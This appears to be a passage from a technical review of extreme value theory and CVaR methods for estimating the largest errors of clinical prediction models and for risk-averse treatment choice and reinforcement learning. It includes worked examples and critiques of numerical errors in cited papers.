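The first step puts all variables on a common scale. If F_j(x) is the share of patients whose value of variable j is at most x, the new value is

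v_j = 1/(1 − F_j(x_j))

A reading at the 99th percentile becomes 100, and one at the 99.9th becomes 1,000, whatever the original units. The analyst estimates F_j from the ranks of the data and calculates each patient's overall size, for example the largest of the v_j. Next, the analyst keeps the k patients with the greatest size and divides each patient's v_j by that patient's size. The result is a direction, which shows which variables are extreme together. The classifier predicts the outcome from this direction alone.

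For example, a patient whose breathing rate is at the 99th percentile and whose shortage of oxygen is at the 98th has the new values 100 and 50, so the size is 100 and the direction is (1, 0.5). A patient at the 99.9th and 99.8th percentiles has the values 1,000 and 500, so the size is ten times larger and the direction is the same. The theory assumes that, at large enough sizes, multiplying the size by ten divides the probability by ten and leaves the mix of directions unchanged. If this holds, a rule learned from moderately extreme patients also applies to patients more extreme than any in the data.

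The error bound shrinks as 1/√k, which favours a large k, but it usually covers only the error from a limited sample. Clémençon and Sabourin note that analyses often leave out the bias from including patients who are not extreme enough. This bias grows with k, so choosing k is the same problem as choosing a threshold for a single variable, and it has no better solution.

The method would need some adaptation for vital signs. It treats only large values as extreme, so the analyst would have to enter slow and fast breathing as separate variables. Scores with few possible values, such as those for consciousness, don't fit the common scale well. More seriously, the classifier would assign the same risk to both patients in the example, although the second is surely in more danger. Adding the size as an input would let the risk rise, but predictions beyond the data would then depend on how the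 model extends that rise. The method would still be worth trying on the cases of Pias and colleagues, because all of its training focuses on the region where their models failed.

### Tail events and small classes

In extreme value theory, a rare outcome is a tail event if it occurs exactly when some measurable quantity passes a high threshold. An ALT above 20 times the upper limit of normal is an example. A blood sample labelled with the wrong patient's name is not a tail event, because no measurement places it just above or below a threshold. Mislabelled samples are a small class, and the only ways to recognise such cases better are to collect more examples, find more informative inputs or write better rules.

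If the outcome is a tail event, training on the yes-or-no label usually wastes information. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) compared two ways to forecast high temperatures and winds in south-eastern France. One method directly predicted whether the value would exceed a threshold, and the other predicted the value's whole distribution and calculated the probability from it. The second method consistently gave better forecasts of rare extremes, probably because a yes-or-no label, like a count of liver events, does not record how close each case came to the threshold.

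A neural network can also model the tail of a measured quantity directly. *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models* (2026) describes networks that use a set of inputs to predict the threshold, scale and shape of a generalised Pareto distribution. The shape can only lie between −0.5 and 0.1, which keeps the fit stable but rules out the heavy tails that troglitazone's ALT readings suggested, so a medical version would need a wider range. These networks estimate how large the quantity might become, whereas EVEREST fits its Pareto distribution to its classifier's scores rather than to the X-ray intensity of solar flares. Flares would suit the direct approach, since their classes are ranges of peak X-ray intensity.

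Death is a harder case. Xiu and colleagues plausibly assume that a patient dies when some underlying severity S exceeds a limit s, but nobody measures S. The same patients die when e^S exceeds e^s, so the records are identical on either scale. Yet if S has an exponential tail with scale 0.5, its shape parameter ξ is 0, while e^S has a shape of 0.5. Labels alone therefore cannot determine how heavy the tail is. Xiu and colleagues report that their fitted shapes were mostly positive, as they had expected, but these shapes describe the scale that their network learned for its hidden variables. They are not evidence that severe illness has a heavy tail, and nobody could use them to calculate a return level.

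The same caution applies to other classifiers that use formulas from extreme value theory. *A GEV-Based Classification Algorithm for Imbalanced Data* uses the generalised extreme value distribution to convert a score into a probability, because the curve is asymmetric and flexible. The curve may well suit a small class, but the method doesn't involve any maxima or exceedances. Analysts should judge such methods like any other classifier, by the alerts they produce at the real prevalence and how they perform on difficult cases. An analyst who wants to extrapolate needs a measured quantity, such as an enzyme level, a length of stay or the size of a model's prediction errors.

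## Estimating the largest errors of a predictive model

When a model predicts a number, such as a glucose level or a length of stay, every error has a size, so an analyst can study the tail of the errors directly. Michelucci and Venturini (2025), in *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*, proposed making this analysis part of ordinary model validation. They want a model to have a stated figure that its errors on new data will rarely exceed, similar to the stated measurement error of a scientific instrument.

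### The procedure

The method builds on Monte Carlo cross-validation, in which an analyst repeatedly splits one dataset at random:

1. Split the data into a training set and a validation set, for example 80% and 20%.
2. Train the model on the training set.
3. Calculate the model's error for every case in the validation set.
4. Record the largest error, or every error above a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times with new splits.
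6. Fit a generalised extreme value distribution to the largest errors, or a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses over the threshold.
7. Read off a high quantile, such as the 95% or 99% quantile.

For the largest errors, the level that the maximum stays below with probability q is

m(q) = μ + (σ/ξ)[(−ln q)^(−ξ) − 1]

If ξ is negative, no error can exceed μ + σ/|ξ|. Each round trains a new model, so the result describes models of this type trained on similar data, rather than the particular model a hospital would install.

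### A test on artificial data

In their first experiment, on artificial data, Michelucci and Venturini report a mean absolute error of 6.97 and a 95% quantile of 27.4 for the largest error in sets of 50.

The 27.4 appears to be a mistake. The paper also gives 465.7 as the 95% quantile of the largest squared error. The largest squared error is the square of the largest absolute error, so the quantile for absolute errors should be √465.7, or 21.6. The paper's parameters for linear regression also give 21.6.

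The threshold fit supports the lower figure. With a threshold of 15, a scale of 3.57 and a shape of −0.43, its upper limit is 15 + 3.57/0.43, or 23.3, so an error of 27.4 would be impossible under this fit. The paper gives a 95% quantile of 21.0 from the fit. This is the level that 95% of the errors above 15 stay below, so it measures something different from the 21.6, though the two numbers are close. If, hypothetically, 8% of all errors were above 15, only 0.4% would be above 21.0.

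To compare the two fits, both have to refer to single predictions. The largest of 50 independent errors stays below a given level with probability 0.95 if each error stays below it with probability 0.95^(1/50), or 0.99897, so about one prediction in 975 exceeds that level. With the same 8% share, the threshold fit gives a level of 22.0, within 2% of the corrected block figure. The two fits therefore seem to describe the same errors.

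Michelucci and Venturini argue that the distance between the mean error and the extreme quantile shows how misleading the mean is. Much of that distance arises because one number is an average and the other is a quantile of the largest of 50 errors. If the errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same mean absolute error of 6.97, the 95% quantile for the largest of 50 would be 28.7. The errors in this experiment had a thinner tail than this normal distribution.

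### Seven types of model

The paper also compares seven types of model on artificial data. The table gives the fits to the models' validation errors. The last three columns follow from the published parameters.

| Model | Shape ξ | Location μ | 95% quantile | 99.9% quantile | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.422 | 20.73 | 21.6 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Lasso | −0.441 | 20.73 | 21.6 | 21.8 | 21.9 |
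| Decision tree | −0.521 | 9.69 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Random forest | −0.239 | 8.69 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.277 | 8.55 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| Support vector regression | −0.294 | 7.39 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Gradient boosting | −0.065 | 6.86 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 13.5 |

Michelucci and Venturini single out support vector regression for reducing both average and extreme errors. It does far better than the two linear methods, but gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, has a lower 95% error quantile. Support vector regression has the lower 99.9% quantile because gradient boosting's shape parameter is closer to zero, but the published interval for that parameter, −0.102 to −0.001, is too wide to confirm this ordering.

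The method also makes overfitting easy to see. The random forest's location parameter was 3.6 for the training data and 8.7 for the validation data, and the decision tree made almost no errors on its training data. A tail fitted to either model's training errors would therefore have been useless for estimating its largest errors on new data.

### Two real datasets

The first real dataset has ten measurements and a score of disease progression for each of 442 people with diabetes. Linear regression predicted the score with a mean absolute error of 44.9. The distribution fitted to the largest error in each validation set has a location of 152.4, a scale of 10.7 and a shape of −0.324. Michelucci and Venturini report a 95% quantile of 177.2, but these parameters give 172.8.

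The second dataset, from the World Health Organization, has 1,853 records of life expectancy in different countries and years. The mean absolute error was 2.8 years. The fitted distribution has a location of 18.2, a scale of 1.56 and a shape of −0.296. Those parameters give a 95% quantile of 21.3 years and an upper limit of 23.5, so the 95% quantile of 25.6 years that the paper reports is impossible. Reversing the sign of the shape produces 25.6, which suggests that someone mixed up the two sign conventions for that parameter.

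According to the paper, the model's error will be below these levels in 95% of cases, but the 95% applies to whole validation sets, not to individual patients. Each diabetes validation set has about 88 people, so a single prediction would stay below the 95% level about 99.94% of the time. A doctor who took the paper's statement literally would expect errors above that level nearly a hundred times too often.

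If the errors were normal with the same mean, the 95% quantile for diabetes would be about 194, above the fitted value. For life expectancy, assuming the validation sets again held 20% of the records, it would be about 13 years, well below the fitted 21.3. The tail analysis therefore found unusually large errors only in the life-expectancy data. Some of these may be data-entry mistakes, so an analyst should check the records behind them before relying on any fit.

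### The same patients in every split

The fits treat the recorded errors as if each split supplied new data, but the splits reuse the same observations. In an 80/20 split, the worst-predicted patient has a 20% chance of being in the validation set. If retraining the model hardly changes the order of the patients' errors, that patient supplies the largest error in 20% of the splits, so every quantile of these maxima above the 80th percentile describes one person's error under slightly different training sets. The ten worst-predicted patients then supply 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, of the maxima.

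More splits produce more maxima from the same few people, which narrows the confidence intervals without adding information. The published 95% interval for the location parameter in the diabetes data runs from 152.2 to 152.6. But the 442 patients are enough for only five separate validation sets, and five independent maxima with the fitted spread would give their average only to within about 10 points either way.

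Statisticians have long known about this problem for average errors. If K random splits give scores with standard deviation s, the usual standard error of their mean is s/√K. A widely used correction, which *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) calls heuristic, replaces it with

s × √(1/K + n_test/n_train)

For an 80/20 split, the second term is 0.25 regardless of the number of splits. With 10,000 splits, the uncorrected standard error is about 50 times too small. A worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two algorithms over 50 splits, with a test set one ninth the size of the training set. The correction raises the p-value from 0.000055 to 0.091. This correction applies to means, so analysts cannot simply use it for a quantile of maxima.

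Even ordinary cross-validation, which tests each case once, gives intervals for a model's error that are too narrow. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) reports a simulation in which intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) examined a collection of 2,047 datasets and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time. Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population better than it estimates the error of the model fitted to the available data.

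The life-expectancy data have another source of dependence, since a country can appear up to 16 times, once for each year from 2000 to 2015. Random splits usually put some of its years in the training set and others in the validation set, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a country absent from the training set. Keeping all of a country's records on the same side of each split would be a harder and more relevant test.

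### Testing one model on new data

Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, avoided most of these difficulties. They trained one neural network to approximate a slow program that prices financial options, then kept the network fixed. Because the slow program can price any contract, they could create as much test data as they wanted. They generated 100 independent test sets of 100,000 contracts, fitted a tail distribution to the errors in each, and checked the results against all 10 million errors combined.

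On average, the method estimated that 0.26% of errors exceeded 0.33 cents, and the true share was 0.25%. The tail fits remained accurate for errors as rare as 0.01%, but not for rarer ones, because the estimated upper limit was too uncertain. In a test set of 100,000, that limit falls at roughly the tenth-largest error, so the method failed at about the point where real extrapolation would begin. The conditions were also favourable, since every test contract lay inside the range of the training data.

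Hospitals have no program that generates correct answers for new patients, but they can avoid counting any patient more than once. One round of cross-validation gives one error per patient, or 442 errors in the diabetes data. A threshold at the 90th percentile leaves 44 exceedances. If the shape parameter is near −0.18, as in the paper's threshold fit, its standard error is about 0.12. The 95% interval then includes zero, so these data are not enough to show that the errors have an upper limit. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, describes error bounds for cross-validation that depend on the number of cases in the rare region, so for a region that holds 1% of patients, the effective sample size in the diabetes data is about four.

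An analyst can also bound large errors without fitting a tail. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) places upper bounds on the quantiles of a model's loss using only the ordered losses in a test set. The simplest such bound is a form of the rule of three. The chance that 300 independent errors all fall below the true 99th percentile is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the largest of them is an upper bound on that percentile with 95% confidence. With 442 test errors, the largest is an upper bound on the 99.3rd percentile at the same confidence. To bound a higher percentile, the analyst needs more patients or an assumption about the tail. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that early methods for bounding quantiles this way often overestimate the risk, and later ones give tighter bounds.

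### Tail measures for clinical AI

Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, proposes that hospitals judge AI systems partly by measures from finance, and that they do so continuously after installation. One of these is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst 5% of prediction failures. An invented example shows how it can change a choice between models. Two models predict the blood glucose of ten patients, with these absolute errors in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL):

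| Model | Errors | Mean | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 48 | 8 | 27 |
| B | 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 13, 15 | 10 | 14 |

Model A has the smaller mean error and is more accurate for nine of the ten patients when the errors are matched in order, but Model B's CVaR is about half of Model A's. The CVaR ranking depends on a single patient, who could easily be missing from a small test, like the fatal dose in the dosing example. Model A would then look better on both measures.

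The calculation also has to pool all patients. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) explains that averaging a separate CVaR for each patient would let small errors on most patients offset large errors on a few, as the ordinary mean does.

Chakraborty's main example of tail risk is a model that predicts deaths in intensive care and fails badly for under 5% of patients, such as those with unusual combinations of diseases. The example contains no data, so it illustrates the idea without testing it. The example also describes an extreme error as a predicted probability far from the observed outcome, a definition that can rank a useless model above an accurate one. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a true 5% risk of death, and 50 die. A model that correctly predicts 5% for everyone is wrong by 0.95 for each patient who dies, so its CVaR for the worst 5% is 0.95.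 A model that predicts 50% for everyone has a lower CVaR of 0.5.

Chakraborty's formal definition avoids this by using a "clinically meaningful" loss, such as the harm from delayed treatment, but someone still has to measure that harm for each patient. In a unit that treats 200 patients a month, a monthly CVaR for the worst 5% would be calculated from ten patients.

The paper's only numerical evidence is a simulation of a model in use for 12 months while the outcome gradually becomes more or less common. The AUC stays near 0.83, but calibration error, the gap between predicted risks and actual frequencies, rises from 0.02 to 0.12, and CVaR from 0.08 to 0.28. Both exceed their safety limits by month 6. The simulation supports monitoring something besides the AUC, but calibration error alone would have been enough to detect the problem. Chakraborty acknowledges that the framework still needs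 testing in real hospitals.

The other borrowed measure is cumulative regret, the total loss from a system's decisions minus the loss from the best decisions in hindsight:

R(T) = Σ [ℓ(a_t) − ℓ(a_t*)]

Here a_t is the action taken at decision t, a_t* is the best action in hindsight, ℓ is the loss, and the sum runs over T decisions. Chakraborty applies regret to software that recommends watching slow-growing cancers instead of treating them early. Suppose watching is right for 95 of every 100 patients and shortens the lives of the other five by two years each. Regret then grows by 10 years for every 100 patients.

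Regret measures this accumulation, which an accuracy of 95% does not show. But if no test could have identified the five patients in advance, even the best doctor would have had the same regret. A fairer comparison is with the best policy that uses only the information available at the time. Estimating that policy's results requires knowing what would have happened to patients under treatments they did not receive, which ordinary hospital records do not contain.

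### Large errors and harmful errors

These measures are not useful if the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it causes. In the glucose example, suppose model A's error of 48 came from predicting 358 mg/dL for a patient whose true level was 310. A doctor would consider either value far too high. Suppose model B's error of 15 came from predicting 77 for a patient whose true level was 62. That patient has dangerously low glucose but the prediction looks normal, so the smaller error could do more harm.

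Diabetes researchers deal with this by plotting each reading against the true value on an error grid, which is divided into zones by the error's effect on treatment. *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* distinguishes this clinical accuracy from analytical accuracy, which is the numerical agreement between readings. The five zones on one common grid run from errors with no effect on treatment to errors that could be dangerous. A tail analysis could use a harm score from such a grid in place of the raw error, though a score with only five levels would be better suited to counting the errors at each level than to fitting a generalised Pareto distribution. The grid also has to suit the patients, and *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* points out that nobody has developed one specifically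 for newborns.

The cases that matter most may be scarce in the test data. *Accuracy of blood-glucose measurements using glucose meters and arterial blood gas analyzers*, a review of studies in critically ill adults, covers more than 6,000 samples, but only 58 to 81 for each measurement method were in the low range. Errors were more frequent in this range, but according to the review, there were too few samples to compare devices.

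Other cases are missing altogether. If patients go elsewhere for later care, the hospital may never learn what happened to them, and the model may have made its worst errors on those patients. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that even unlimited data of this kind may not determine which of two models has the smaller CVaR. Suppose a hospital knows the outcomes of 25% of its patients, half of whom had an adverse event. One model predicts no event for everyone, and the other predicts an event for everyone, so they are equally accurate on the known patients. If none of the other 75% had an event, the CVaR for the worst half is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. If all of them had one, the values are reversed.

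Mansouri assumes a limit on how far the odds of an event can differ between patients with known and unknown outcomes who share the same characteristics, then calculates the full range of possible CVaRs. If the odds differ by at most a factor of two, between a third and two thirds of the patients with unknown outcomes had an event. The CVaR of either model is then between 0.75 and 1, so the models still cannot be ranked. Tracing missing outcomes narrows the range, especially if the hospital starts with those that could change it most. In an experiment with loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this way removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16% when the researchers chose outcomes at random.

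A model may also do worse at a new hospital, as the National Academies warned. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* reports such a decline for a septic shock model tested on patients in Amsterdam, and *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* reports one for models of childhood appendicitis.

Retraining can help, but how much depends on the method. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of moving models between three collections of intensive care records, with 216,536 stays in all. Fine-tuning, the usual approach of continuing an existing model's training on local data, consistently did worse than the alternatives. These studies measured overall performance. The largest errors may change even more, because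 a kind of patient who is rare at one hospital and common at another can account for most of the largest errors without much effect on the average. A hospital would therefore need to estimate the largest errors again after any retraining, using records of its own patients that were left out of the retraining.

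## Choosing treatments by their worst outcomes

Doctors and algorithms usually look for the treatment with the best average outcome. They could instead look for the one with the best CVaR, which here means the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, give the example of a knee replacement. A patient has the operation only once or twice, so the range of possible results may matter more to them than the average over hundreds of operations. But the average is still a sensible guide to a single operation if the scale used to score outcomes gives disability and death their full weight. CVaR is more useful when people want extra protection against the worst results or do not trust the scale.

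CVaR is harder to optimise than to calculate, because a change in treatment can change which patients are among the worst. In 2000 the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that removes the need to identify those patients first. For a loss X and a worst share s,

CVaR = the minimum over c of c + (1/s) × average of max(X − c, 0)

Suppose that ten patients would have the following numbers of days of serious illness under two treatments (the figures are invented):

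- Treatment A: 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 36 (mean 6.0)
- Treatment B: 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 11 (mean 7.2)

For the worst 20%, the expression is c plus half the total number of days above c.

| c | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 36 |
| 4 | 21 | 20 |
| 6 | 21 | 13 |
| 8 | 22 | 10 |
| 10 | 23 | 10.5 |

The minimum is 21 for A (the average of 6 and 36) and 10 for B (the average of 9 and 11). Treatment A is better on average, but B is better for the worst 20%. With only ten patients, the worst 5% is half a patient, so the formula gives the single worst outcome, which is 36 for A and 11 for B.

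An optimiser can adjust c and the doses together to minimise the whole expression. The best c is a value at risk. If each loss is a linear function of the doses, the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve with many thousands of variables.

### Dose limits in radiotherapy

A radiotherapy plan sets the intensity of each beam so that the tumour receives enough radiation and nearby organs receive as little as possible. Software divides the patient's scan into small blocks, called voxels, and calculates the dose in each as a weighted sum of the beam intensities. Doctors then set dose-volume limits, such as allowing at most 33% of an organ to receive more than 12 gray (the unit of radiation dose). In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Radiation Treatment Planning with Dose Constraints*, Fu, Ungun and colleagues (2018) explain that these limits make a plan hard to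 optimise because the software must decide which voxels may exceed the dose. In an organ of 1,000 voxels, there are more than 10^270 ways to choose 330 of them.

A dose-volume limit is a limit on value at risk, with voxels in place of patients. The CVaR version limits the mean dose to the most irradiated 33% of the organ, a constraint that a linear programme can include. Kishimoto and Yamashita (2016), in *A Successive LP Approach with C-VaR Type Constraints for IMRT Optimization*, credit this replacement to a 2003 paper by Romeijn and colleagues.

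The two limits are not equivalent. Suppose an organ has ten voxels with doses of 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14 and 20 gray, and at most 30% of them may receive more than 12. Only two voxels exceed 12, so the plan meets the dose-volume limit. But the CVaR, the mean of the highest three doses, is 15, so the plan fails a CVaR limit of 12. Planners therefore have to search for a looser CVaR limit that gives about the same result, which Fu and colleagues count as a drawback. However, if the hottest voxel received 60 gray instead of 20, the plan would still meet the dose-volume limit, while the CVaR would rise from 15 to about 28.

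Kishimoto and Yamashita regard this sensitivity as a defect. They solve the problem, drop outlying voxels from the CVaR limit and solve it again. This may be acceptable for organs that tolerate a hot spot confined to a small part of the tissue. In the spinal cord, where a high dose can cause injury, removing the hottest voxels from the limit would defeat its purpose.

*Conditional Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with General Affine and Nonlinear Constraints* (2020) also applies CVaR limits to tumours, where the danger is too little radiation. One of its clinical criteria requires at least 95% of the target to receive 68 gray, and the corresponding CVaR limit applies to the mean dose to the least irradiated 5%. *Improving Observed Decisions Quality using Inverse Optimization* (2024) uses linear CVaR approximations in a method that proposes better dose limits for existing plans. Both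 papers study planning methods, so they do not show that hospitals routinely use CVaR limits.

Radiotherapy planning software calculates the dose in every voxel, so planners can see the whole tail of the dose distribution without extrapolating. This advantage is rare in the field.

### Learning a series of treatments

Many illnesses require a series of decisions, such as how much insulin to give after each meal. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns to make such decisions from rewards. At each step, it observes the patient's state, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on what happens next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the return is the total reward over a course of treatment. Most methods maximise the average return, but Keramati and colleagues wanted to quickly find the policy with the best CVaR.

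Their algorithm estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action in each state. It then makes rarely tried actions look better than the data suggest, so that it will try them again. If F(x) is the estimated share of returns at or below x, and the algorithm has tried the action n times, it replaces F(x) with

max(F(x) − k/√n, 0)

for every x below the highest possible return, where k is a constant. This moves some of the worst returns to the top of the scale. For example, suppose that an action seems to give a return of 10 in 25% of cases and 50 in the rest, that the highest possible return is 100, and that k is 0.5. The CVaR for the worst 25% is 10. After four tries the adjusted CVaR is 50, after 100 tries it is 18, and after 10,000 it is 10.8. A bad action therefore loses its appeal as evidence accumulates. Keramati and colleagues proved that the adjusted CVaR is optimistic with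 high probability when the policy is fixed and the number of states is finite, but they did not prove that the algorithm finds the best policy.

The researchers tested the algorithm on two medical simulators. In the HIV simulator, it chose one of two classes of drug, both or neither, every 20 days for 1,000 days. In the diabetes simulator, it chose one of six insulin doses after each of five meals. The diabetes simulator was an open-source version of one the FDA had accepted as a substitute for certain pre-clinical trials. The researchers tuned the algorithm on one simulated adult and tested it on three others. The table shows the share of episodes during learning in which blood glucose became dangerously low or high, averaged over ten runs.

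| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The optimistic method also reached a good CVaR much faster in the HIV simulator. However, both columns of the table come from algorithms designed to maximise CVaR, so they show the benefit of better exploration but not whether patients do better under a CVaR policy than under one that maximises the average. Keramati and colleagues considered that comparison uninformative because the objectives differ, but a doctor would want to know how much average benefit patients give up for the extra protection.

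The worst 25% of outcomes are also not rare, and Keramati and colleagues recommend the method only where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. The restriction is necessary, since an algorithm that explores optimistically will sometimes try a harmful treatment because it has little experience with it. Later researchers have worked on much rarer outcomes, and on learning from hospital records instead of by trial and error.

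### A shortage of bad outcomes

An algorithm that optimises the CVaR for the worst 5% of outcomes may need 20,000 simulated courses of treatment to get 1,000 bad ones to learn from, because only one in twenty falls in the tail. To get 1,000 from the worst 0.1%, it would need a million.

Extreme value theory can use moderately bad outcomes as well. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (Troop and Godin, 2019) applied it to the simpler problem of choosing repeatedly from a fixed set of actions. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) extended it to series of decisions. Its algorithm simulates a batch of outcomes under the current policy, uses an automatic test of fit to select a threshold between the 79th and 98th percentiles, and estimates the CVaR from a generalised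 Pareto distribution. It then changes each policy parameter slightly, re-estimates the CVaR and moves the policy in the direction that lowers it.

In the first test, each batch had 2,000 outcomes and the target was the worst 0.2%, so the usual estimate was an average of four numbers. The Pareto method found the best policy faster, especially when the tail was heavy. The simulated outcomes had shape parameters of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the variance is infinite for the last two, so an average of four extreme outcomes is nearly useless. But the test was ideal for the Pareto method, because the researchers drew the outcomes from an exact generalised Pareto distribution.

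In the second test, from finance, the seller of a stock option had to decide what share of one kind of risk to hedge. The best share was about 60%, based on a million simulations. With batches of 1,000, the worst 0.1% is a single outcome. The Pareto method again had smaller errors, but neither method converged on the best share. Davar and colleagues attribute this to bias in both estimates.

This method is too slow for neural networks because it needs an extra batch of simulations for every parameter. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, avoided this by calculating every parameter's effect on the estimated CVaR at once. Their hedging network has about 9,900 parameters, so the older method would have needed about 9,900 extra batches for each training step.

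Pérez Mendoza and Godin compared two networks trained to minimise the CVaR for the worst 0.1%, one using the Pareto estimate and the other using the ordinary average. On 100,000 new price paths, both had a mean hedging error of −1.31, and their largest errors were similar (48.8 and 50.1). On 3,000 paths selected for extreme market movements, the Pareto network's mean error was 10.03, compared with 17.49 for the other network. They rightly warn that this does not mean overall risk fell by as much. In a separate comparison of training runs, the two methods reached similar final CVaRs.

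The results from the two sets of paths are also hard to reconcile. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should belong to the extreme group. For the ordinary network, 5% of errors in that group were above 49.2, so about five of the 100 should have been above that level. Yet the largest error across the 100,000 paths was 50.1, and a maximum that low would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

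Both hedging studies estimate the shape of the tail from the mean m and variance v of the excesses:

ξ = ½ − m²/(2v)

This estimate is always below 0.5, however heavy the tail is. It may be adequate for hedging errors, but it would be too low for a tail like that of troglitazone's ALT readings, where ξ seemed to be near 1.

### Simulated robots

Two other groups tested extreme value methods on simulated robots. In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023), Somayaji NS, Wang and colleagues penalised the robots on a random 5% of the occasions when they exceeded a safe speed or angle. Their method, EVAC, learns the distribution of future penalties and rewards for each action and replaces the part beyond the 96th percentile with a generalised Pareto tail. The table compares EVAC with three other risk-averse methods.

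| Robot | Time beyond the safe limit, EVAC | Time beyond the safe limit, other methods | Total reward, EVAC | Highest total reward, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 17–41% | 1,502 | 1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11–56% | 257 | 374 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 15–20% | 173 | 588 |

EVAC was clearly more cautious, and on HalfCheetah it lost almost no reward as a result. On Walker2d, its reward of 588 was about 70% below the best, though it varied greatly between training runs. EVAC's average overshoot on Walker2d was also about twice that of the other methods, even though EVAC is meant to prevent extremes.

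The Pareto tail probably did not work by describing a real tail. Every penalty for a given robot was the same size, so the total penalty had an upper limit and its distribution had no heavy tail. Somayaji NS and colleagues also fitted the Pareto distribution to the network's own predictions above the 96th percentile, not directly to observed returns, so any errors in those predictions would carry over to the fitted tail.

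Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limited the cost of bad behaviour instead of including it in the reward. The usual method in this field keeps the expected cost below a limit. With a limit of 25, it would accept a policy that costs nothing in nine runs out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Gao and colleagues' method, EVO, requires a high quantile of the cost to stay below the limit:

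mean cost + a quantile of the excess above the mean ≤ 25

They report that EVO's cost quickly fell below the limit and stayed there, while it earned rewards comparable to a leading method that limits expected cost. But their graphs show average costs, so a reader can't tell how many individual runs exceeded 25. Their guarantee of "strict constraint satisfaction" likewise applies to the expected cost of each new policy, not to every run.

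The tail estimate also has weaknesses. The threshold is the mean cost, much lower than the theory behind the generalised Pareto distribution calls for, and the main experiments fitted the tail to only 20 values. To get more data, Gao and colleagues reuse runs from earlier policies and multiply each cost by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This gives the right average but the wrong distribution, because it creates costs that no robot incurred. For example, a cost of 10 with a ratio of 3 becomes a cost of 30.

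Both papers include a proof that a Pareto tail makes estimates of extreme quantiles less variable, but their formulas overstate the reduction because they assume as many observations above the threshold as in the whole sample. With a threshold at the 96th percentile, only 4% of observations are above it. For a target at the 99th percentile, the formulas give a variance 33 times smaller, but after correction for this error it is only 1.3 times smaller.

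### Medical methods that limit the average cost

None of these extreme value methods was tested in medicine. Recent methods designed for patients mostly use averages. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) learned a policy for treating sepsis from MIMIC-III intensive care records. The policy maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total of each safety cost below a limit. A "guardian", a kind of novelty detector, also discourages treatments and patient states that are rare in the records.

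A limit on expected cost can allow severe harm to a few patients. Suppose the cost is the number of hours with dangerously low blood pressure and the limit is two hours. If 95% of patients under a policy have none and 5% have 40 hours, the average is two hours and the policy meets the limit. A two-hour limit on the CVaR for the worst 5% would rule the policy out, because those patients average 40 hours.

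An expected-cost limit does give some protection if it is strict enough. When costs can't be negative, the CVaR for a share s is at most the mean divided by s, so keeping the mean below 0.1 hours guarantees a CVaR of at most two hours for the worst 5%. But such a limit would also reject a policy under which every patient has 12 minutes of low blood pressure, which may be harmless. Expected-cost limits are easier to estimate because every patient contributes to them, which is probably why they are more common.

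Yan and colleagues report that their policy reduced estimated mortality by 78% and increased reward by 51% compared with the doctors' decisions. No patients were treated on its recommendations, and such a large effect on deaths from sepsis is a reason to doubt the estimate.

The theory behind the guardian also appears to contain an error. For a gap of 0.01 between the guardian's two coverage thresholds, the published formula implies that 19 records are enough for 99.9% confidence, while the standard inequality of this type would require about 34,500. The discrepancy arises because the published formula squares the number of records instead of the gap. In any case, the researchers used a different kind of detector in their experiments from the one in the theorem.

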